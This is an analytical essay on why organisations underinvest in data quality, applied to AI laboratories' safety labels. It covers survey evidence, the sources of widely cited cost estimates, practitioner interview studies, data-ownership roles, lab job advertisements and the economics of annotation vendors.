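For example, suppose errors would cost a company $480,000 a year if nobody checked its data. Each round of checking costs $50,000 and removes half of the remaining loss. The last column shows what managers would calculate if three-quarters of the losses were hidden from them:

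| Rounds of checking | Cost of checking | Cost of remaining errors | True total | Total that managers see |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $0 | $480,000 | $480,000 | $120,000 |
| 1 | $50,000 | $240,000 | $290,000 | $110,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $220,000 | $130,000 |
| 3 | $150,000 | $60,000 | $210,000 | $165,000 |
| 4 | $200,000 | $30,000 | $230,000 | $207,500 |

Three rounds would be best, but these managers would stop after one, thinking they were being careful with money, and this would cost the company an extra $80,000 a year.

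Managers could also overestimate the cost of errors. If a salesperson convinced them that errors cost four times as much as they really do, the managers would pay for five rounds, and the true total would be $265,000, which is $55,000 more than necessary.

A company can easily add up what it spends on maintenance, because it knows the hours, fees and software involved. Haug and colleagues think the cost of errors is much harder to estimate, since so many of the effects are indirect. Managers at their car-parts company decided that perfectly accurate prices would take too much work and aimed for more accurate ones, without trying to calculate an optimum. Applying the model to safety labels would be harder still, because a laboratory may not know which errors are damaging and so can't fix those first.

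### What companies measure and budget for

Surveys suggest that many companies have never weighed the losses from poor data against the benefits of good data. In 2005, the Data Warehousing Institute (TDWI), a training and research association for data professionals, surveyed 750 people, most of them corporate IT staff. *Taking Data Quality to the Enterprise through Data Governance* (Russom, 2006) reports that 36% said their company hadn't studied whether poor data was causing it losses, and 49% said it hadn't studied the benefits of good data. Nearly half thought their data was worse than everyone in their organisation believed. When asked how they judged data quality after an IT project, 70% said they reacted to problems as they came up, and only 25% said they ran regular audits.

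The same survey also gives some evidence against neglect. In it, 38% expected their data-quality budget to grow, 42% expected it to stay the same and only 4% expected a cut. The share with no plans for a data-quality initiative had fallen from 48% in 2001 to 24%. Russom gives much of the credit to new laws on financial reporting and security, which suggests that regulation can change what companies spend on data. But the survey doesn't cover the size of budgets, so even one that doubled could still be far too small.

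TDWI published the results of another survey in 2009, mostly of people at companies with revenues above $1 billion. In TDWI's *Question and Answer*, Katherine Hamilton of Pitney Bowes, which co-sponsored the survey, reported that 63% of respondents said their companies had never tried to measure what poor data cost them. Almost half didn't measure data quality at all. The two main barriers to improvement were that management didn't see it as essential and that it was hard to make a business case. Hamilton described a vicious cycle in which companies don't measure the damage, so nobody can make a good argument for spending money to reduce it.

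Hamilton also said that poor data typically costs at least ten times what the respondents thought, but she gave no evidence. Some of the interview's other numbers are hard to reconcile. She said 17% of respondents rated their data as less than good, while the interviewer said a third rated it as poor.

Companies still had trouble measuring data quality in 2025. Drexel LeBow and Precisely surveyed 505 data and analytics leaders at large companies in the US and Europe for *2026 State of Data Integrity and AI Readiness* (2026). The most common obstacle to high-quality data, named by 29%, was the difficulty of measuring quality. About half made data quality a priority for 2026. The report calls data quality a "persistent, underfunded challenge" but gives no figures for what companies spend on it. Gartner (2025) found a broader measurement problem among 504 data executives, 30% of whom said their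 top challenge was being unable to measure how data, analytics and AI affected business results.

Survey answers also depend heavily on who gives them. In the Drexel LeBow and Precisely survey, 87% of leaders considered their data ready for AI, compared with 12% of respondents in the previous year's survey, which included many engineers and analysts. Companies are unlikely to have improved that much in a year. The earlier respondents were more junior, but over half also worked at smaller companies, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from rank. Still, it would be unwise to judge a laboratory's safety data only by asking the people in charge of it.

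### Where the famous numbers come from

Where measurements are lacking, consultants and software companies have published some very large estimates of the cost of poor data. In an early one, TDWI estimated that poor customer data cost US businesses $611 billion a year in postage, printing and staff time. PropertyCasualty360's *Poor Data Quality* (2002) describes TDWI's report, which six data-quality companies sponsored.

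The TDWI report's example of an insurer shows how quickly such sums grow. The insurer receives two million claims a month, each with 377 pieces of data. If 0.1% of them are wrong, it has about nine million errors a year. The report assumes that a tenth of these errors matter and cost $10 each to deal with, for a total of roughly $10 million a year. At $2 per error, the total would be less than $2 million.

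The most famous estimate is that bad data costs the US $3.1 trillion a year. Redman helped spread it through his 2016 article, and in 2023 he explained where it came from. About ten years earlier, IBM had published the figure in an infographic on big data, which it has since taken down. Redman had wanted a defensible number for years, but he worried about repeating this one because it was equal to about 18% of the US economy. When he asked IBM how it had arrived at the figure, people there were "pretty cagey" about the method but stood by the result.

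Redman tried to check the figure himself by borrowing calculations from manufacturing, reviewing his case studies, and considering whether hidden data factories could account for so much money. Then his son asked what would change if the number were off by a trillion dollars. Redman decided that the exact figure didn't matter much, and wrote the article partly to get people's attention with an outrageously large number.

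His son had a point about getting attention, but the figure's accuracy matters much more to a company deciding between one round of checking and five. The 2016 article also states as fact that IBM's figure is based on hidden data factories, although IBM had never explained its method. The 2023 account describes this only as an idea that Redman had tested.

Redman's other well-known estimate, that bad data costs most companies 15–25% of their revenue, has a traceable but weak basis. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Seizing Opportunity in Data Quality* combines three estimates to reach it. Experian, which sells data services, put the cost at 23% of revenue. One consultant put it at $20,000 per employee, and another found that companies wasted 16–32% of their effort dealing with data.

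Only the Experian figure is a share of revenue. A cost of $20,000 per employee is 20% of revenue at a company that takes in $100,000 per employee, but 5% at one that takes in $400,000. If wages make up 30% of a company's revenue and its staff waste 16–32% of their effort, the wasted wages come to about 5–10% of revenue. The article doesn't explain how it converted the other figures or why they should apply to most companies.

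The US Geological Survey's page *Value of Data Management* uses the same range for a different measure, crediting the consultant Larry English with the claim that poor data can cost companies 15–25% of their *operating budget*. It gives no method either.

Repetition can make one estimate look like several. *Quantification of the Impact of Data Quality*, a textbook chapter, cites two sources, Redman and Haug et al., for the claim that poor data costs large companies 8–12% of revenue. But Haug et al. were only reporting Redman's figure, and they noted how little research supported such numbers.

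Estimates by individual companies vary just as much. In the 2009 TDWI survey, fewer than 20% of respondents thought poor data cost their company over $1 million. *How to Stop Data Quality Undermining Your Business* (Moore, 2018) reports an average of $15 million from a Gartner survey. IBM's *A compounding threat* cites a 2025 study in which over a quarter of organisations put their losses above $5 million a year. The surveys covered different companies, and a few huge losses can pull up an average. It is also unclear how respondents could know their losses, since many companies in the 2009 survey had never tried to measure them.

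Many of these sources have something to sell. Pitney Bowes, IBM and Precisely all offer data-quality products, and Redman sells advice. The sponsors of Russom's report reviewed its survey questions and drafts, and TDWI said it looked for sponsors who wished to "evangelize" a new approach. TDWI did remove academics and vendors' employees from the sample, which reduces the risk of bias.

Sellers benefit from high cost estimates. Some also sell tools for measuring data, so they benefit from the finding that companies don't measure theirs. That finding is nevertheless more believable than the cost estimates, because an IT manager is likely to know whether the company has ever tried to measure the cost of bad data, even without knowing what that cost is. Academic researchers with no product to sell also complained that hardly anyone had measured it.

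### Whether more spending would have paid

Even a reliable estimate of the losses wouldn't show that companies should have spent more, and the surveys mostly report opinions on whether they should have. In Russom's survey, 43% said their company believed that a data-quality initiative could pay for itself, 19% said it didn't and 38% weren't sure. The answers had been almost the same four years earlier. Drexel LeBow and Precisely found that 71% of organisations with a data governance programme had high trust in their data, compared with 50% of those without one. But well-run companies may be more likely to have both a programme and high trust, and high trust doesn't mean the data is accurate.

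There are also anecdotes about companies that refused to spend on data quality. Canter (2004), in *CDI*, describes a $15 million customer database project with no budget for it. Spending between $250,000 and $500,000 would have greatly improved the data, but the contractor in charge feared a delay. A British financial company made its successful data-quality programme one of its first cuts when business slowed. Both stories resemble the capability trap. However, Canter worked for a company that sold data-quality software, and doesn't say what either decision cost.

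USGS gives smaller examples with clearer costs. One office hired a contractor to collect data but didn't supply the right standards, so the results were worthless and collecting the data again cost $65,000. Another office found that it had 14 inventories of the same roads, with too little documentation to tell which was best. Redoing one would take about $36,000 of work. An AI laboratory could easily make either mistake, by sending a vendor an unfinished guideline or losing track of which guideline an old set of labels followed. In the first case, writing down the standards would almost certainly have cost less than $65,000. But people remember these cases because they went wrong, and nobody recorded how often offices skipped the paperwork without any harm.

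According to IBM, the software company Unity took in inaccurate data in 2022 that corrupted the training data for its machine-learning advertising models, and it lost about $110 million in revenue. Unity could estimate the loss because its models directly affected its sales. Bad safety labels may not visibly affect revenue, so their cost is probably even easier to miss than the cost of bad business records.

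That makes it reasonable to suspect that laboratories also have hidden data factories, but it would be a mistake to apply a figure like 20% of revenue to them, because AI developers depend on training data more directly than a car-parts supplier depends on its price lists, and they test their models constantly. Some may already know what their bad labels cost. To measure that cost, a survey would have to ask the engineers who use the labels how many hours they spend fixing them, and ask the people who commission the labels what it would have cost to get them right the first time.

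## What practitioners say about credit and responsibility for data

Surveys suggest that many companies neglect their data, but they don't explain why people who know better accept this. Several research groups have asked people who build AI systems who gets credit for data work, what hinders it, and who is responsible for fixing mistakes. Few of the respondents worked at a leading AI laboratory, so most of their answers are indirect evidence about safety data.

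### The data cascade interviews

The best-known study of this kind is Google's *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). The researchers interviewed 53 people who were using AI for purposes such as diagnosing cancer and detecting landslides, where a bad prediction could hurt someone. Twenty-three worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries. The researchers asked them about data cascades, which are chains of failures that start from an early, unnoticed data problem.

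"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work" found that 92% of participants had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more on a single project. It identified four triggers. The shares of participants reporting each trigger add up to more than 100% because some described several.

| Trigger | All 53 participants | The 16 in the US | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
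| A messy physical world | 54.7% | 62.5% | Bad weather moves a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | 25% | A model predicts poaching in the wrong places |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 12.5% | Field partners leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 12.5% | A robotics team loses four months of data because of missing notes and changed formats |

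The poaching case shows how a cascade develops. A team in India trained a model to predict where poachers would strike and gave its predictions to wildlife patrols. The patrollers objected that the locations were wrong. After working with them more closely, the developers learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The patrols were already understaffed, and following the model could have concentrated them in a few areas while poachers moved elsewhere.

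An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have caught this. Developers usually hold back some records and check whether the model predicts them, but attacks that nobody recorded are missing from the test too. A reward model has the same weakness if its developers test it on labels from the raters who produced its training data. If those raters all preferred the response with the US hotline, a reward model that shares their preference will score highly.

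Sambasivan and colleagues think early action could have prevented most of the cascades, and some of the precautions they describe took little effort. One US team had a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean and kept thorough field notes. A note about someone's lunch break later allowed the team to save a large part of its dataset.

The 92% figure is less alarming than it looks. The definition of a cascade covers anything from wasted effort to injured patients, and most developers could probably recall an example in a 75-minute interview about data. The study has no comparable figure for trouble caused by buggy code or bad management. The researchers chose people with relevant experience and found others through professional networks and referrals, so the sample isn't representative. They also relied on interviewees' accounts because the pandemic kept them from watching anyone work.

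The participants also worked in settings very different from a modern AI laboratory. The interviews took place in 2020, and 29 of the 53 participants worked on health, food or farming. Only five worked mainly with language, and none came from a laboratory building frontier language models. The most common trigger, physical changes such as wind moving a camera, hardly applies to chatbots. The others apply more easily. A rater may know little about suicide prevention, a vendor may care more about volume than accuracy, and someone may forget to record which guideline a batch followed.

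Those three triggers were less common among the US participants. Only two of the 16 reported a cascade from conflicting rewards, compared with eight of the 14 in Africa. But the US participants mostly reused existing data, while most of the others had to collect their own through field partners. A laboratory that orders new labels from a vendor is more like the Indian and African projects in that respect, so the lower US figure is not good evidence that American laboratories have less to worry about.

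### What people get credit for

A healthcare developer in India said that everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work. Participants said that publishing a paper on a new model could bring citations and a job offer. Improvements to data were harder to track, so employers rarely rewarded them.

Participants often rushed their data work because deadlines and thin margins limited how much they could improve it. They struggled to persuade clients and funders to pay for good data collection and labelling, especially in India and the African countries. Clients expected "magic" from AI and took little interest in the data behind it, and some developers responded by tuning their models to look good in demonstrations.

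The people who collected the data had even less reason to do it well. Nurses, farmers and wildlife patrollers often had to fit it around their existing jobs for little or no extra pay. One startup founder recalled a community health worker who had once collected good data but gave up because the salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month either way. In a few cases, field workers who were paid nothing extra, or were paid per task, made data up. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this behaviour when an employer can count records but can't easily check them, though a few anecdotes don't show how common it is.

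Sambasivan and colleagues describe participants as deeply committed to the people their systems affected and well aware that data quality mattered, so ignorance and indifference don't explain much of the underinvestment. Practitioners' education was more of a problem, since university courses mostly use clean practice datasets. An academic in the US said that computer scientists never learn to collect data.

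The interviews partly match the capability trap, in which deadlines leave too little time for checking and the damage appears much later. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. But the slowest ones came from changes in the physical world after launch, such as drifting sensors, so more checking before the deadline might not have prevented them.

Red-teaming can also have low status. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven said it started only after developers had built the product, when fixing a serious flaw would be expensive and might delay the release. One red-teamer said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defending team win. On a government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four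 part-time interns. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant firm on AI safety, to keep regulators away without spoiling the product for customers.

These accounts suggest that a company can collect evidence of unsafe behaviour and then give the people who found it too little authority to act on it. But more than half of the participants had under a year of experience, and several were university researchers. Many of the others tested applications such as shopping and social media tools. A large laboratory that uses red-team data to train its own models has a stronger reason to listen to its red-teamers.

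### Undervalued, or valued but poorly specified?

Attitudes to data seem to have changed as language models improved. For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024), researchers at Google interviewed ten colleagues who worked with data for the company's language models. All ten considered data quality their biggest challenge and priority. One described a "big paradigm shift" away from caring mainly about volume.

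Practitioners had no shared definition of quality. One person said a colleague might consider a dataset excellent while others disagreed, and there was no objective way to settle it. A developer of curation tools said people couldn't agree on the criteria for safety data either, let alone apply them at scale.

Their checks were often informal. All ten looked through data in spreadsheets, and one described reading the first ten examples and perhaps a few from the middle. If one label in 20 is wrong, someone who reads ten at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes. With 100 labels, as in Redman's Friday Afternoon Measurement, the chance falls below 1%. Both figures hold only if the reader can recognise a mistake, which is doubtful if nobody has agreed on the criteria.

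Some practitioners also described gaps between teams. A model developer said their team assumed the data team had "fixed everything" and looked at the data only if the trained model behaved oddly. Someone who worked on infrastructure said various teams contributed parts of a dataset, which nobody really reviewed because nobody was able to.

Qian and colleagues also found evidence that Google took safety data seriously. Participants liked spreadsheets partly because they could easily share them with the directors and lawyers who reviewed high-stakes safety fine-tuning data. Some participants thought their own habits were worse than other people's. The interviews lasted only half an hour each, and ten people can't represent all of Google, let alone its competitors.

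More recent interviews outside Google found similar problems. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 people at nine organisations between April and June 2026 for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. Nine of the interviewees worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, while only a few worked on foundation models (large general-purpose models) or data services. They described teams that each looked after one data source, model or check, with nobody responsible for the whole chain. A mistake could pass through several stages that each looked fine before anyone noticed it.

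One engineer worked with laser scans of roads, which had far too many labels for people to inspect. The team trained a model on the labels and then looked for examples that the model predicted badly, on the theory that those labels were probably wrong. This finds scattered mistakes with little manual work. But because the model learns from the same labels it checks, it tends to miss mistakes that most of them share.

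The participants also disagreed about what quality meant, partly because they used data for different things. One person working on foundation models considered data good enough only if the developer had a clear legal right to use it. Car developers worried more about rare events. A manager who studied crashes realised that the worst ones destroyed the recording equipment, so a dataset of 10,000 crashes could omit most of the fatal ones. Gopinath and colleagues suggest asking whether data is good enough for a particular purpose, since data good enough for training may not be good enough for proving that a car is safe.

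AI agents keep notes from earlier tasks to use later, a new type of data that may have no owner. A data architect described a coding agent that responded strangely until someone cleared its corrupted memory. Only three participants discussed agent memory in depth, so this is an early warning rather than a firm finding. The problem would matter for safety data if developers trained new models on records of agents' work without checking what was in the agents' memory at the time.

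For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 papers and interviewed ten researchers who had labelled data, nearly all of whom had also managed labelling projects. They argue that teams often leave important labelling choices undocumented and treat agreement among raters as proof of quality. They also say the field has long undervalued data work, but they cite Sambasivan and colleagues for this, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Harvey, a former industry data scientist, acknowledges being quick to notice when people undervalue such work.

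There are some signs of improvement. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) describes several companies that have experimented with changing annotators' pay, offering them mental health support, and improving their communication with engineers.

"Valued but poorly specified" describes data work at Google in 2024, and at the organisations in the 2026 interviews, better than "undervalued" does. But poor specification can keep data work undervalued. If nobody can define good safety data, a manager will struggle to tell who has improved it, and will find it easier to promote someone who raised a benchmark score. Organisations can also call quality a priority without rewarding the people who improve it. Comparing promotions among people who curate data and people who develop models would provide better evidence, but neither Qian and colleagues nor Gopinath and colleagues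 did so.

If a laboratory has a quality-control problem because its managers undervalue checking, they could pay for more of it. But if the managers haven't decided what a good label is, paying for more checkers will mostly produce more disagreements.

### Owners, stewards and custodians

Large organisations have a fairly standard way of dividing responsibility for data. In *Data ownership model* (2026), the UK government describes it for public bodies:

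- A data owner is a senior person who is accountable for a dataset's meaning, content and quality. The owner approves changes to it but doesn't need to know it in detail.
- A data steward is an expert on the subject who looks after the data from day to day. Stewards maintain definitions and documentation, monitor quality, and investigate and fix problems.
- A data custodian is a technical specialist who runs the system that holds the data, controls access to it and carries out the owner's requirements.

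Suppose a company keeps a database of delivery addresses. The head of sales might own it and decide how accurate the addresses need to be. A steward who understands deliveries would define what counts as a complete address and find out why drivers keep returning parcels. A custodian would change the order form to require a postcode.

A data owner needs money as well as a title. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *Data Governance Roles* requires an owner to have "authority, budget, and resources". Without these, the owner of a company's address data could be blamed for bad addresses without being able to pay to correct them.

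Under the UK guidance, an organisation that receives data from a third party becomes the owner of its copy and has to manage its quality. If AI laboratories followed this rule, they couldn't leave the quality of purchased labels to their vendors. Open datasets need an owner too. The owner of a public preference dataset that ten developers use would be responsible for correcting it, but would still need a reason to pay for the work.

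When a company doesn't assign these roles, everyone can agree that the data is bad without anyone fixing it. In MIT Sloan Management Review, Redman writes that business units think data quality is IT's job, while IT thinks it belongs to the business. Each side is partly right, because IT can't tell whether a customer has moved, and the sales team may know but can't redesign the database. Redman wants senior managers to give the business primary responsibility. His description comes from experience, not a count of companies, and whether appointing stewards improves data is a separate question.

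The UK government wrote its guidance mainly for structured records, such as personal details. Safety labels often depend on contested judgements, so a data steward's most important task at a laboratory might be getting someone with authority to settle them.

### Where responsibility could fall between teams at a laboratory

An AI laboratory divides the work among more groups than "business" and "IT". Post-training researchers, who train the model after it has learned to predict text, are the main users of safety data. The following is a rough match between the usual groups and the enterprise roles:

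| Group | What it does with safety data | Closest enterprise role |
|---|---|---|
| Policy authors | Write the rules that labels should follow | Steward, for definitions |
| Human-data operations | Turn rules into instructions, manage vendors and review batches | Steward, for day-to-day quality |
| Vendors | Recruit raters and deliver labels | Supplier, and custodian while they hold the data |
| Post-training researchers | Choose the data for each training run | User, and perhaps owner in practice |
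| Safety teams | Test the model and report failures | User, and sometimes the customer who orders the data |

Nobody in the table is clearly the owner, and the steward's job is split in two. This can cause trouble even if every group does its own work well.

Suppose the policy authors decide that the chatbot should direct people in distress to help. The operations team turns this into instructions but doesn't mention location. The vendor's raters prefer the response with the US hotline, and the vendor reports that the raters nearly always agree with each other. The operations team accepts the batch because it meets the contract. The researchers see that their reward model predicts the labels well, so they train the chatbot with it.

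Months later, the safety team discovers that the chatbot gives US phone numbers to people in Nairobi, and adds a few hundred examples of better answers. These may fix the chatbot, but nobody corrects the original instructions or labels, and the researchers reuse both for the next model. A steward would trace the failure to the missing line about location and mark every label based on the old instructions. An owner could stop the researchers from using those labels until someone had rechecked them.

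A policy change could produce a standoff much like the one Redman describes. For example, the policy authors might want 40,000 old labels rechecked under a new rule but have no labelling budget. The operations team's budget is for new data that the researchers have ordered, and the researchers would rather spend the money on the next model. The recheck may not happen even if all three groups think it is worthwhile.

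Responsibility can also lapse at the last step, when someone assembles the data for a training run and must check that no safety dataset is missing.

Whether a laboratory has these gaps depends on how it assigns the work. At a small one, the person who writes the policy might also read the labels and train the model. At a large one, people can still talk to each other without a formal owner, and an owner who has to approve every change could slow the work down.

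### What laboratories have made public

Job advertisements are some of the best public evidence of who does what, but they show what a company wanted from a new employee, which may differ from how its teams work.

OpenAI's division of work roughly matches the table. Its *Model Policy Manager* job advertisement describes a team that develops categories for safety policy and criteria for evaluating models. A separate Human Data team organises the collection of labels. The *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns* advertisement is for a go-between for researchers, vendors, raters and engineers, who would also work out with the researchers how to measure quality.

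OpenAI's advertisement for a *Safety Program Manager, Human Data* describes the closest thing to a steward for safety data. The manager would write instructions, train raters to apply them consistently, and review their labels. OpenAI wanted at least one or two years of relevant experience, and someone who would tackle "grunt work" as enthusiastically as more visible tasks. Someone this junior could probably spot a bad rule, but might struggle to get the policy team to rewrite it or the researchers to wait.

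In a newer job advertisement, OpenAI gives its policy staff some of the same duties, including writing guidance for labellers and settling disagreements. That could help a lot, because the people who write a rule would see how raters misread it. But each team could also assume that the other has checked a batch. The advertisements don't show how OpenAI divides the work between the two teams.

Anthropic comes closer to making one person responsible for data. Its *Data Operations Manager* advertisement gives the manager responsibility for the entire data pipeline, "from requirements to production", for research that includes safety. The manager would also choose vendors and set quality standards. But other roles overlap with this one. An engineering manager would be responsible for the tools vendors use and for ensuring the data meets the company's training goals.

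Managers may also have to divide their attention between safety data and other data. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Data Operations Manager, Knowledge* (2025) describes one person serving the teams that work on Claude's skills and knowledge as well as the Safeguards and Frontier Red teams. If a capability team and a safety team both needed data before a launch, this manager might have to choose between them.

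The salaries don't suggest that laboratories see all data work as menial. Anthropic offered its data operations manager $250,000–365,000 a year. OpenAI offered its research program manager $239,000–328,000 and its safety program manager $125,000–175,000. The lower salary isn't good evidence that OpenAI values safety data less, because the safety job was more junior and the advertisements may date from different times. A fairer test would compare the pay of people who work on data with that of people of similar seniority who work on models.

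The advertisements for Anthropic's data operations manager and OpenAI's two program managers all mention quality, but none mentions the maintenance work of updating old labels or retiring obsolete ones. Someone may well do this work, since advertisements don't list every duty. Still, the jobs are mostly about getting new data to researchers quickly, which is the kind of work that an organisation in the capability trap would favour.

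Qian and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Google, where data teams obtain and clean human data, modelling teams train on it, and safety teams enforce policies. They don't identify anyone who is accountable for a safety dataset from start to finish.

No laboratory appears to have published a full account of who is responsible for its safety data. The missing details include who can reject a dataset, who pays for relabelling when a policy changes, and who must approve leaving a dataset out of a training run. It is also unclear how many people do this work and whether curating data helps them get promoted.

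Developers sometimes leave out even basic facts about their labels. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Google's papers on its early Gemini models didn't indicate how much preference data the company had collected or whether it had filtered the data. The papers described how Google prepared its raters only in general terms. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a model behaves as its developer intended in the instructions to raters.

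## What annotation costs and where the money goes

AI developers rarely publish what they spend on data, but vendors often announce their revenues, and journalists have seen some vendors' accounts. These figures are most useful for testing the claim that developers spend too little on human data overall, because they hardly ever separate safety data from other data, or the cost of checking data from the cost of producing it.

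### What laboratories spend

The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) reports that there are no good statistics on total spending on annotation, but that investors and industry insiders estimate it at over $10 billion for 2025. About five companies paid the vast majority of that, which works out to roughly $2 billion each on average.

Vendors' reported revenues add up to much less than $10 billion. Surge AI, which sells human ratings and expert-written data, made $1.2 billion in 2024, according to *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025). Its rival Scale AI made a reported $870 million that year and expected $2 billion in 2025. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals to write and grade training data, made about $360 million in 2025. Even if Scale hit its target, the three companies' revenues total only about $3.6 billion. Surge's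 growth since 2024 and the many smaller vendors would fill part of the gap, and laboratories' own annotators might fill more, but the $10 billion estimate could also be too high.

Mercor's finances are the best documented. The Information saw documents showing gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that make foundation models, and Mercor lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the documents, adds that June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced that investors had put in another $750 million, valuing the company at $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

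Other vendors have grown just as fast. Handshake, a job site for graduates that moved into AI training, was making $150 million a year from it in November 2025. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) later put the figure at nearly $1 billion. Adding up these gross revenues can count the same money twice, because vendors sometimes buy from each other. In early 2024, for example, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers.

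Figures on what the laboratories spend are scarcer. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that in September 2025 Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a website, where a model attempts tasks and a grader scores it.

Chinese laboratories seem to spend less, at least in the United States. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, an average of roughly $80 million each. Forbes got this figure from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It leaves out spending on Chinese vendors and the laboratories' own staff.

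The leading laboratories spend so much on human data that it is hard to call them unwilling to pay for it. Handshake's chief executive said the company had more orders than it could fill, and the founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that its revenue was limited mainly by the difficulty of making more tasks at the quality customers required. A laboratory willing to pay could therefore still be short of good data because vendors can't produce enough of it.

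But large budgets don't show that laboratories spend enough. An extra dollar might still return more than a dollar, and vendors think it would. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* argues that laboratories could waste computing power unless they also improve their training environments, which Mechanize sells. Mercor estimates that the leading laboratories have only 2–5% of the data they need. Both companies would gain from higher spending, and their claims aren't about safety data.

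### Comparing data with compute

One way to judge whether data spending is low is to compare it with spending on computing power. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total estimated 2024 revenues of data-labelling companies, including Scale, Surge and Mercor, with the total computing cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The revenues were about 3.1 times the computing cost.

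This comparison overstates spending on data relative to computing, because the computing costs cover only the final training runs. Zhu and Kang say they left out the cost of building data centres and of the research that comes before a final run. The vendors' revenues cover everything they sold, including data for experiments, for abandoned models and for customers who don't make chatbots. If laboratories used five times as much computing power on experiments as on final runs, total computing costs would be six times as high, and data would cost about half as much as computing instead of three times as much. The revenues also leave out annotators whom the laboratories employ directly, an omission that understates spending on data.

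Zhu and Kang also estimate that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024. They attribute this largely to Mercor and don't expect it to continue. The estimate is hard to believe even for that year, because Scale and Surge alone made about $2.1 billion in 2024, and dividing that by 88 gives only about $24 million for 2023.

Zhu and Kang's examples of individual models rely on an assumed price. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about $500,000 on computing power to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning on around 140,000 samples. Zhu and Kang assume that each sample would cost $100 for a person to label, which comes to $14 million, or 28 times the computing cost. MiniMax didn't say what it actually paid.

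Barber and Denain use a much broader measure of compute and reach the opposite conclusion. They cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. That implies OpenAI alone spent around $9.5 billion in 2025, nearly as much as the rough estimate of the entire industry's spending on human data.

Neither ratio can show whether laboratories underfund data. A laboratory should spend far more on compute if more compute would improve a model greatly and more labels would hardly help, and far more on labels if the opposite is true.

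Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate far larger sums for a different, hypothetical expense, which is paying people to write the text that models learn from before any safety training. Developers copied most of this text from the internet for free. The estimate assumes that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150.

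For every one of the 64 models Kandpal and Raffel studied, writing the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model, even at such low pay. For GPT-4, it would have cost about 300 times as much. They use this to argue that developers owe writers compensation. Nobody actually paid these amounts, and we can't use them to decide whether a developer should buy more safety labels or check the ones it has.

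### Where a vendor's dollar goes

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子's summary. For the first half of 2026, that would be roughly $410 million, leaving $205 million for recruitment, software, managers, other costs and profit. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025, and the company expects it to reach 56% by 2030. If contractors' pay remains its main direct cost, their share of revenue would fall below half.

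Mercor could raise its margin without making the data worse by selling the same dataset to several customers. Barber and Denain report that environments and tasks cost four or five times as much when one customer buys exclusive rights, so a vendor with enough customers might earn more by selling non-exclusively. But Mercor could also raise its margin by paying people less or giving them less time.

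These accounts don't show how much is spent on checking. Some contractors write grading criteria while others review them, and Mercor pays both, so the $410 million includes an unknown amount spent on curation. Laboratories also do some curation themselves. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese industry report by 硅星人Pro, quotes an insider who said that 90% of researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek do data-related work. If that is roughly right, much of DeepSeek's spending on data goes to salaries.

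Kandpal and Raffel cite public estimates of annotation pay that range from about $1 to $50 an hour. Surge's platform has paid around $30 an hour. In late 2025, Mercor said its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average, according to Fast Company Middle East. Mechanize has argued that low-paid data work is disappearing, but Perrigo disputes this in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (2025).

A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each per day, or just over an hour and a half of work at $85 an hour. Some contractors have other jobs and want only a few hours, but others depend on the work and can't get enough hours.

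### How contracts affect the work

Customers generally pay vendors an agreed price for a task or project, while vendors pay many of their experts by the hour. This gives vendors a reason to shorten the job. Suppose a laboratory pays $1,000 for a task that takes an expert eight hours at $85 an hour. The vendor keeps $320. If it cuts the time limit to five hours, it keeps $575, as long as the laboratory doesn't notice any difference in the work.

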